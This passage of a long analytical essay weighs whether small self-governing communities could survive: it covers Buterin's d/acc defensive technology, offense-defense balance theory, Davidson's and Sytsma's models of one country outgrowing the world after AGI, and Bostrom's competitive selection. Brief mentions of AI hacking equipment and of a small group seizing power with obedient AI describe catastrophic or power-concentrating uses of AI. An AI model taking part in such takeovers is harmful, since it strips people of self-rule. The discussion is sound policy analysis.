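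Buterin states the political claim behind it most clearly in his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025). He argues that liberal and decentralized arrangements do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. Nozick describes a similar outcome, in which customers all drift towards the strongest protection agency.

Buterin distrusts plans that depend on a benevolent protector. He points out that giving the best weapons to the good side works only if the strongest power is good in most conflicts, now and in the future. He also ran nine polls on highly advanced AI across three online platforms, and in every one, most respondents would rather delay it by ten years for everybody than let a single company, government or international body control it. The polls were small, and people who follow a blockchain founder probably distrust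 central authority more than most people do.

### Switzerland and the hills of Southeast Asia

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. His other example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott describes peoples who lived for centuries beyond the reach of lowland states. Buterin contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppe, where the terrain offers little protection. He thinks the best location makes trade easy and invasion hard, as in Switzerland or on an island.

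Both examples are weaker than they look. A French army occupied Switzerland in 1798 and replaced the old cantonal governments with a centralized republic. In 1815 the great powers guaranteed Swiss neutrality, and the cantons now share a federal army, so mountains are not their only protection. Scott limits his account of Zomia to the period before about 1950, because roads, aircraft and modern communications have since let states into the hills. New inventions can also overcome older defensive technology, so a community would have to keep updating its defenses.

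In the later essay, Buterin says he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not the lords and castles of feudal Europe. A castle protected a lord from his own peasants as well as from other lords. Similarly, if a community in an archipelago had good enough defenses, its rulers could stop people from leaving and ignore UniGov's threats. Defensive technology would then preserve communities whose members want to escape, much as safe borders protected Mobutu in Zaire. This is less likely if individuals own the defenses, as they own the locks on their doors.

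### Physical, biological, cyber and information defense

*My techno-optimism* divides defensive technology into four kinds. Physical defense includes systems that shoot down missiles, but Buterin thinks people undervalue resilient infrastructure. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation. He wants tools that let people live comfortably without long supply lines, and gives the example of Starlink, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion. Such tools would also reduce economic dependence, since a community with its own power and water is harder to blackmail.

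Biological defence includes clean indoor air, tests for viruses in wastewater, and vaccines that local laboratories could make from published instructions within a month of an outbreak. An air filter protects its owner without threatening anyone else. Disease reached the Moriori decades before their conquerors did, so a remote community has good reason to want such protection even if its neighbours are friendly.

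Cyber defense protects computers and the things they control. Buterin's examples include secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as being a citizen, without revealing anything else. Cryptocurrency wallets hold hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives thieves a strong incentive to break into them, yet most of the money has gone unstolen for over a decade. Weak defenses tend to concentrate power. Spam made it so hard to run an independent email service that a few large providers now handle most email, much as Nozick argued that protection agencies would consolidate.

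Information defense deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as disputes over misinformation. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on Twitter that adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of the correction. Such a system would help members of a community judge outside ideas. A strict religious town would rather keep many of those ideas out, so it would still need something like UniGov's broadcasting rules.

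Good defenses would also leave communities with less to punish each other for. Communities that can make a vaccine quickly have less reason to fight about quarantines, and those with secure computers have less reason to hunt down each hacker abroad. This would help if Buterin is right that groups without a central authority are bad at deciding whom to penalize. He reached that conclusion after persuading an online funding scheme to let people pay to reduce a project's grant as well as to increase it, a change many of them hated.

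None of the four kinds of defense does anything about a neighbour who has more children.

### When one side's safety frightens the other

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out much of the theory behind this in 1978. He studied the security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Two peaceful neighbours can end up in an arms race because neither can be sure that the other's army is only for defence.

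How bad the security dilemma gets depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis combined these two factors to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm, and even strike, like aggressors | Weapons still worry the neighbours, but peaceful states can all be fairly safe |
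| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states are safe, and an aggressor's weapons give it away |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled a world where defense has the advantage but is hard to distinguish from offense. Buterin is aiming for a world where defense has the advantage and is easy to recognize, with devices like air filters that plainly cannot be used to invade anybody.

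Suppose that two communities cannot tell whether each other's weapons are meant for attack or defense, and that defense has enough of an advantage that spending 50 cents offsets a dollar of the other side's arms. If one community spends an extra $10 million, the other responds with $5 million, the first with $2.5 million, and so on. Their total extra spending never exceeds $20 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, the responses are $15 million, $22.5 million and $33.75 million, and they keep growing until one community runs out of money or attacks.

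In the top left case, Nozick's "existential" utopians, who want only to live in their own way, might have to invade their neighbours to feel safe. They would give up the chance to expand in return for a reliable guarantee of safety, but there is no guarantor to provide one. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) also argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

Jervis thought a strong enough advantage for defense could make aggression next to impossible, provided that states were roughly equal in size. The members of an archipelago may start out equal and then grow at different rates, so this condition could fail just when a small community needs protection.

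A partial improvement in defense may even do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is much easier than attack. They do worse when attack is much easier, because war is likely, though it tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, where they need large armies to keep the peace and fight large wars when peace fails. If the model is right, d/acc could leave a world where attack is much easier worse off by strengthening defense only partway. But the model measures the welfare of states, and a community that cares most about keeping its own laws might prefer an expensive standoff to a quick, bloodless conquest.

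### Whether inventions favour a side at all

Before 1914, most European governments believed that attack had the advantage, and they planned for a short war in which striking first would help. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. General staffs made that mistake about weapons they already owned, so the backers of d/acc will find it hard to judge whether inventions that don't exist yet will favor attack or defense.

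The political scientist Keir Lieber doubts the usual view that inventions fall neatly into those that favour attack and those that favour defense. *Grasping the Technological Peace* challenges it by examining railways, the new artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. His book *War and the Engineers* develops the case and argues that politics matters more than technology. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* judges that he mostly succeeds.

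The effect of a weapon depends heavily on how well it is used. Tanks allowed Germany to conquer France in 1940, but Jervis accepted that France could have stopped them if it had used its own tanks properly. Funding the development of a machine does not determine who will learn to use it well. A small community with few soldiers and little money for training may well learn more slowly than its rivals.

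The balance is also hard to measure after the fact. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that it rarely changes, citing in part a graph of deaths in conflict over several centuries that has no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. Few people die when defense is so strong that nobody attacks, but few may also die when attack is so strong that the victims surrender at once, as when Hong Kong lost most of its autonomy without a battle.

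Even if defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, they may reveal little about their owner's plans. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a dispute about this. Defensive realists hope that states can infer one another's intentions from the forces they build. Offensive realists think this is impossible, because an aggressor has a strong incentive to look harmless.

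These criticisms weaken the case for military defenses much more than the case for biological ones. Air filters protect people without requiring great skill from them, and they have no known use in an attack. But the defenses that are easiest to classify as purely defensive do the least to stop an army.

### More spending can help the attacker first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between offense and defense can change when both sides spend more, even if nobody invents anything. People often describe it instead as a fixed ratio, such as three attackers for every defender. A wall along a whole border, for example, is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half wall.

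Their model of an invasion suggests that small communities can be harder to defend than large ones, even against an attacker with equal forces. Suppose that an attacker can cross a border at any of ten places, that each side can usefully deploy at most 1,000 soldiers at each place, and that every defender stops two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its soldiers evenly. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker sends everyone to one place, meets 100 defenders, and gets 800 soldiers through. With 5,000 on each side, there are 500 defenders at every crossing, enough to stop all 1,000 soldiers the attacker can use there.

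Even an attacker with 50,000 soldiers would not get through, since only 1,000 can fight at each crossing. Once a defender has covered every crossing, no numerical advantage is enough to conquer it. If a fixed advantage such as ten to one were enough, a faster-growing neighbour would eventually reach it. The absence of such a threshold is the best theoretical reason to hope that technology could permanently protect a small community from a huge one.

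But the model covers only one round of fighting, and a rich neighbour could keep sending new armies until the defenders were exhausted. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth. Small communities also have more border to defend for their size. A community with a hundredth of its neighbour's land, in the same shape, has a tenth of the border, so if both are equally crowded, it has ten times as much border to defend per person.

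Missiles probably behave differently. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, ten missiles produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty. The defender is therefore worse off when both sides spend more, and can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Drones might be able to form a solid screen because they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are not sure that they will.

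### Ten flaws in a program

Computer security is closer to the border example. An attacker looks for a flaw in a program that the defender has not yet found and fixed. If the program has *N* flaws, the attacker has the time and tools to find *A* of them and the defender *D*, and they search independently, the expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

as long as neither *A* nor *D* is larger than *N*. The table uses a program with ten flaws.

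| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds the same number | Usable flaws if the attacker finds all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When each side goes from finding one flaw to finding five, the attacker gains because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. Beyond five, the defender gains because few flaws are still known only to the attacker. In the last row, the attacker's budget no longer matters.

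AI that finds flaws automatically should move both attackers and defenders down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected it to favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run, though they thought the early effect could favour either side. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

The bottom row is hard to reach in practice. The model assumes that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first and that nobody adds new ones, but programmers add flaws whenever they write new code. If every month of searching finds 90% of the remaining flaws, a program with 1,000 flaws still has ten after two months, and one may be enough for an intruder. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders gain a clear advantage only if they can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

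### Who gets the tools first

The table assumes that both sides improve together, but one may get a new tool earlier. Suppose that the old tools find one flaw in ten and a new AI system finds nine. If only the attacker has the new system, it can use 8.1 out of every ten flaws. If both sides have it, the attacker can use 0.9, and if only the defender has it, 0.1. A community is therefore about eighty times as exposed when only the attacker has the new system as when only the defender has it.

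A developer can give defenders a head start by offering a powerful tool to selected users before anyone else. The head start lasts until attackers get something equally good, perhaps by copying the tool or downloading one that a rival developer has published. Defenders have to use that time to fix the weaknesses they find. A bank with a large security staff may do that in days, while a town with one technician could take months.

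Small communities that run the same software as everyone else would get much of the benefit without being on the list, because when a large company fixes a flaw in a common program, every user can install the repair. Soldiers can't protect everyone in this way, since those guarding one border aren't guarding another. But a community that writes its own software, perhaps because it distrusts outsiders, has to find its own flaws. If the developer leaves it off the list, it must search with the old tools while others use the new ones.

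Early access therefore protects small communities by making them depend on the developer, who decides which of them count as defenders. Publishing the tool for everyone would avoid that dependence and fit better with Buterin's preference for open technology. But if the tool only raises the number of flaws each side can find from one to five, publishing it makes everyone less safe. Nobody can be certain beforehand where on the table a new tool will put the two sides.

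Buterin would also make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their systems without putting anyone in charge of them all. The burden would be heaviest for small communities, which must secure the same programs as large ones with fewer people.

### If the defenses are late

Buterin found the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay came from people who worry about AI safety. They said the world could build all these defenses if it had fifty years before very powerful AI arrived, but if it has only a few years, someone has to slow down the dangerous inventions as well as speed up the good ones.

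Profit and rivalry may also draw inventors away from defensive technology. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the proposal relies on people building only technology that meets its standards, and on everyone else still admiring them for it long after its present supporters are dead. Incentives often reshape a culture, though religions have kept customs alive for that long. In an archipelago, a community that ignored the standards and built better weapons could gain land or influence, and competition would then favour its habits over those Buterin proposes. Buterin himself argues against slowing technology down on the same grounds, because he expects whoever cheats most on a slowdown to get ahead.

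To address the problem of time, Buterin would start with liability and keep a stronger measure in reserve. In *d/acc*, he suggests building a chip into industrial AI hardware that would stop it from running without weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. In an emergency, the aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people prepared their defenses.

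The signature requirement creates a central authority, though the proposal was meant to spare small communities a powerful protector. Any one of the three bodies could shut down large AI systems everywhere by refusing to sign. But the bodies could not single out one community, as UniGov's army could, because the signatures would work for either all machines or none.

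## Whether one country could outgrow all the others after AGI

Buterin's inventions would help a community under attack, but they would do little about a peaceful neighbour that becomes a thousand times richer. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work people can do, might let one country become that much richer than the rest. It could then dominate them without having broken any international rule. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

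### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries' output today grows roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could end this stability. Countries can now use extra output to build more machines but not more workers. With AGI and good robots, they could build both. More output would then provide more labour, which would produce more output, so the growth rate would keep rising. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

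In the simplest version, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Its output after *t* years is then

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is how strongly size raises growth. Take two economies of 60 and 40, with *k* = 1/6000 a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
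|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 2% | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so it must fail before then. Real growth would stop at some limit of technology or resources. Davidson thinks an economy near that limit might double in weeks, but his argument works even if it doubles only every couple of years.

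The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years behind, so it reaches 60, the larger one's starting size, in year 50. That lag is a modest disadvantage when growth is 1% a year, but it leaves the smaller economy hopelessly behind when output doubles in months. A shorter lag can also matter if growth speeds up. At today's growth of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the lag stays the same, the larger one will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

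### Why the leader needs more than half

Trade affects which countries can outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other countries could trade among themselves as a bloc three times its size, and they would outgrow it. So a country or bloc can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output.

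Davidson thinks AGI could let one country outproduce the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. The comparison is generous to his argument, because Britain's rise took 400 years and still left it with far less than half of world output.

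The United States and its allies already have slightly more than half. Davidson's rounded shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. If Australia alone left, the others would have less than half.

A bloc with a secure majority could refuse to trade with outsiders and still pull ahead of them, so it could demand terms that preserved its lead. Alexander's self-sustaining islands would fall further behind every year. To keep up, a community would have to join the bloc and accept whatever it asked in return.

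The leader would still depend on trade, since no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He argues that the leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and that rapid growth would soon make up the loss.

How soon a country recovers from cutting off trade depends on when it does so. In the example above, an economy that fell from 60 to 20 would take 200 years to get back to 60, while one that fell from 6,000 to 2,000 would recover in two years. A country that wanted to outgrow the others would therefore do best to keep trading until growth was fast, or to withdraw gradually. Its partners could infer little about its later plans from decades of open trade.

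### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to those who copy, buy or steal them. Other countries can start from finished technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed.

AI techniques have been hard to keep secret so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Customers can train their own systems on an AI system's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

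Davidson also expects the new machines to appear mostly outside the leading country. If the United States had AGI first, its companies could sell a huge amount of AI thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains.

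To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, which make the country richer but reduce its share of the world economy. Davidson thinks such a large effort is most likely if a small group seizes power with the help of obedient AI, or if a bloc decides to outgrow its rivals for reasons of ideology or security. America and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips and could extend those controls. He says he is more uncertain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument.

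History gives countries that are behind only limited reason to expect they will catch up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) points out that output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The inventions of the Industrial Revolution did reach Mali, but too slowly to keep the gap from widening.

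AI may spread just as unevenly. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), people in Singapore use AI 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and Canadians 2.9 times as much. If heavy users also gain more in productivity, AI could reverse poorer countries' recent tendency to catch up. But these figures are early, and a country's current share of users is weak evidence of how well it will copy robots later.

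Copying lets a follower keep up only if the delay is short compared with the time the leader's output takes to double. The next table shows how a follower would compare with the leader if copying had reduced the follower's lag. It uses year 99 of the example, when the leader's output is 6,000 and will double in six months.

| How far behind the follower is | Follower's output | Follower's share of the two economies |
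|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 118 | 2% |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 year | 3,000 | 33% |
| 5 weeks | about 5,500 | 48% |

Five years is very quick by historical standards for a whole economy to catch up, but here taking that long leaves the follower with a seventh of the total.

### A small country with a long lead

One reader of the essay argued that Davidson expects too much from countries copying each other's technology. The reader imagines that one country is the first to have an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. Its technology then advances a hundred times as fast as normal, so a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it is obsolete. Spying also gets harder, because few or no humans know the secrets.

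On this view, a country as small as Israel might outgrow every other country if nobody attacked or blockaded it. The reader conceded, though, that the United States would probably catch up fast if it had more than ten times as much computing power as Israel.

Davidson replied that other countries would have strong AI too, either bought from the leader or built elsewhere at slightly lower quality, so copying would speed up along with inventing. The leader would also need the help of companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the runner-up. The dispute depends on whether anyone else has comparable AI during those six months, and on how quickly the leader can turn ideas into factories.

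Davidson roughly calculated how fast a single company's capital would have to grow to exceed the rest of the world's. Suppose the company controls all of the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the company's capital has to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that pace the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He later decided that the nine months should start after the intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better. That makes the scenario more plausible, though he still thought it unlikely.

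If the reader is right, the members of an archipelago would have to watch one another's laboratories as closely as their armies. A growing population or a large army is easy to see, but a small community six months ahead in AI might look much like its neighbours.

### Splitting up and locking in

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent that could be used against its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of world output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and this could continue until only two people were left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

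Davidson doubts that the fear would stop everybody, since some would take the risk and others might use AI to make binding promises not to split. He puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc with a common ideology, such as democracy, might trust its members not to form a smaller one, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

The objection should be stronger in an archipelago. Its communities live apart because they have no common ideology, so members of a majority coalition formed to outgrow the rest would have good reason to distrust one another. But that distrust would not protect against a single community that grows past half of total output on its own.

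Even a leader that outgrew everyone might lose its advantage, because the others can catch up once it has nothing left to invent. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could claim the resources of space while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

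Suppose a country has 90% of world output and claims 90% of that energy. Other countries may later copy all of its technology, but they will have only a tenth of the energy to use it with. Its temporary lead would then become permanent, even though it claimed no more than its existing share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim over 90% of the solar system. It might manage this by being first, but other countries would have good reason to object while they still had 40% of output.

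### When a lead compounds

Davidson treats diffusion as something a leader either blocks or doesn't. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models diffusion as competing with forces that widen the gap between leader and follower. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead is self-reinforcing and the follower can no longer close the gap through its own policies.

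The model tracks four gaps between a leading country and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have to run it, and how much other capital they have. The leader gets a temporary head start in the first three. When the head start ends, the lead either fades or keeps growing.

If hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps decide which. Call the technology gap *T* and the deployment gap *D*. Each year they change by

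change in *T* = *βD* − *dT*

change in *D* = *ρT* − *sD*.

The leader learns from using its AI, and *β* measures how much this improves the technology. Diffusion closes the technology gap at rate *d*. Better technology persuades more people to use it, with strength *ρ*. Saturation closes the deployment gap at rate *s*, since the leader eventually runs out of places to use AI while the follower still has plenty. The lead compounds when

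*β* × *ρ* > *d* × *s*.

This is because a constant technology gap of *T* eventually produces a deployment gap of (*ρ*/*s*)*T*, which is enough to support a technology gap of (*β*/*d*)(*ρ*/*s*)*T*. If that is larger than *T*, the technology gap grows.

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, *β* = 0.05, *ρ* = 0.1, and *d* and *s* are both 0.25. The lead fades because *βρ* (0.005) is smaller than *ds* (0.0625). If both gaps start at 0.1, or about 10%, learning at first adds 0.005 a year to the technology gap while diffusion removes 0.025. In the long run, the gaps halve about every four years.

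In the "development flywheel" case, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and *d* and *s* are both 0.2, so *βρ* is 0.81 and *ds* is 0.04. Starting from the same gaps, learning adds 0.09 a year and diffusion removes only 0.02, so the gaps double about once a year. After five years each gap would be about 3.3, which means a 27-fold lead because the model measures gaps in logarithms.

The leader would run short of chips and electricity long before that. The shortage would slow the growth of its lead but may not stop it, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. Let *μ* be how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and *c* the rate at which the hardware gap otherwise closes. If investment in other capital responds quickly, the lead still compounds when *β* × *μ* > *d* × (*c* − *μ*). In the flywheel case, *μ* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side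 is 0.02. The gaps then double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

An intelligence explosion makes *d* negative. A technology gap then widens by itself, and the lead compounds however weak the other feedbacks are.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

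| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

For every head start, the parameters implied that the lead would fade in 20% to 24% of runs. In the remaining runs, the lead was compounding too slowly to reach a hundredfold in 20 years, and the leader's income at the end averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. A longer head start therefore mostly made compounding leads larger, with little effect on whether a lead compounded.

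About half of all runs, 2,024 of them, reached the hundredfold gap, but this share depends on how many runs had an intelligence explosion, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of dominance. The range for *d*, from −0.5 to 0.3, produces an intelligence explosion in five runs out of eight, or roughly 2,500. Of those, 1,942 (78%) ended in dominance, compared with only 82 (between 5% and 6%) of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-ten chance would expect dominance about 13% of the time.

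Even that figure would be too precise. Sytsma let *β* and *ρ* take any value from 0 to 1 because there is no historical evidence to narrow them down. The extreme value of −0.5 for *d* rests on guesses that half of all progress in AI software matters for the gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up is unavailable to the follower. The shares describe how the model behaves across these ranges, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts.

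The model also holds the rate of diffusion constant, though a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at some large size instead of growing forever. And because the model has only two blocs, it cannot represent the alliances that European states used against conquerors.

### Acting before the gap is large

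Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to expand. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

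| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The right-hand column rests on only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large. The follower can interfere with the hardware and income that the lead depends on when there is no intelligence explosion. During an explosion, the leader's technology keeps improving itself, and even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average. Strong denial worked in about a quarter of the explosive runs if the follower began early, and that share fell quickly the longer the follower waited.

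In a shorter newsletter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says that weak early action consistently beat strong late action. The full results are less uniform, since without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. The newsletter also gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one, so the follower usually has some time to act.

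Most small communities could not use denial, because the leader doesn't buy anything essential from them. The Netherlands could, as long as ASML's machines remained hard to replace. A community without such leverage would need allies who had it, or might be tempted to attack the leader while it still could.

### When a rich neighbour ends self-rule

A community that has fallen far behind may still govern itself. Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone.

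Outgrowing other countries does make coercing them much cheaper. A country with a hundred times its neighbour's income could match the neighbour's entire output by spending 1% of its own income on arms. At the one-percentage-point gap in growth used earlier, reaching that ratio takes about 460 years, which leaves time for alliances, better defenses or a change of fortune. In Sytsma's explosive-growth runs, half of those that reached that ratio did so within about ten years.

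Nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either government, because both could do it terrible damage. Most small communities have no nuclear weapons, however, and a country far enough ahead might find a way to disable its rivals' weapons, though that is more speculative than the growth argument.

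Dependence on the leader's AI could also end a community's self-rule, since the supplier could threaten to switch off the community's hospitals, power stations and factories. The robots on German soil would give Germany some protection, since its government could tax and regulate them, but only if it could enforce its laws against their owner. People in Africa and India had little say over the mines and railways that European companies built there. Davidson also asks whether the leader's companies might buy up most of the world's physical capital, which would leave host countries with little besides their land.

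Yet a community can live for a long time beside a much larger economy. The economy around the Amish is probably at least several hundred times the size of theirs, and most other Americans are content to leave them alone. But the Amish could lose their farms within a few years if the majority decided it needed the land for data centres and stopped enforcing their title to it.

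## Whether communities that value only power would win

The Amish are safe partly because their neighbors want many things besides land. A neighbor with power-maximizing values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves, would have less reason to leave their farms alone. Few people hold such values in a pure form today. But if the communities that hold them grow faster than the rest, competitive selection could make these values common, even though hardly anyone would have chosen such a world.

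### What might stop paying

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that competition could eliminate whatever doesn't help anyone compete. He imagines that people can scan their brains and run the resulting minds on computers, and that some of these minds start to outsource parts of their own thinking. A mind that can buy arithmetic from a specialist firm doesn't need to be good at it, and the same goes for language and eventually for decisions about its own life. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, so competitors gradually replace them. Bostrom thinks a conscious mind matters just as much on silicon, but he fears that this process might leave an economy full of intelligent machinery with nobody conscious in it.

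In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose everything they enjoy. Humor, friendship and dancing helped our ancestors survive and have children, but the fittest worker of the future might do nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom thinks we can infer little about what competition rewards in the long run from the fact that people still spend plenty of time dancing. Human preferences evolved under other conditions and haven't yet adapted to modern ones. For example, anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does.

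Useless-looking behavior can also be useful as a display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and poetry may do the same for a poet. Bostrom doubts that this will preserve much of such behavior. Minds that reproduce by copying don't have to attract mates. Many displays would also be unnecessary if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, as a bank checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch. Some displays also have no value in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

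Bostrom wants to make people less confident that evolution will keep producing things they value, but he doesn't predict either scenario, and he admits that his assumptions may fail. For example, a language module might work well only with an arithmetic module built to fit it. In that case, the most efficient bundle of modules could still look something like a person.

A community in an archipelago could forbid its members from hiring out their minds. Bostrom argues that this would only shift the competition from members to communities, because communities with such rules would produce less than those without them. Communities that foresaw this might drop their rules before being overtaken. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could control the process.

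### A strategy that anyone can copy

Bostrom assumes that communities that value things other than power will compete less well. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the strategy-stealing assumption, under which agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain influence, and so need not fall behind.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In some games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy himself. Christiano offers his version only as a rough approximation. If influence over the future works like a game in which a unit of power is worth the same to everybody, a group with a tenth of the world's resources can copy its rivals' strategies and expect to keep about a tenth of the influence.

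Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about two civilizations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. A probe has to carry an enormous amount of information, so an instruction to start creating happy lives later might increase its storage by only a billionth. Shulman estimates that this might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is much less than the difference luck would make.

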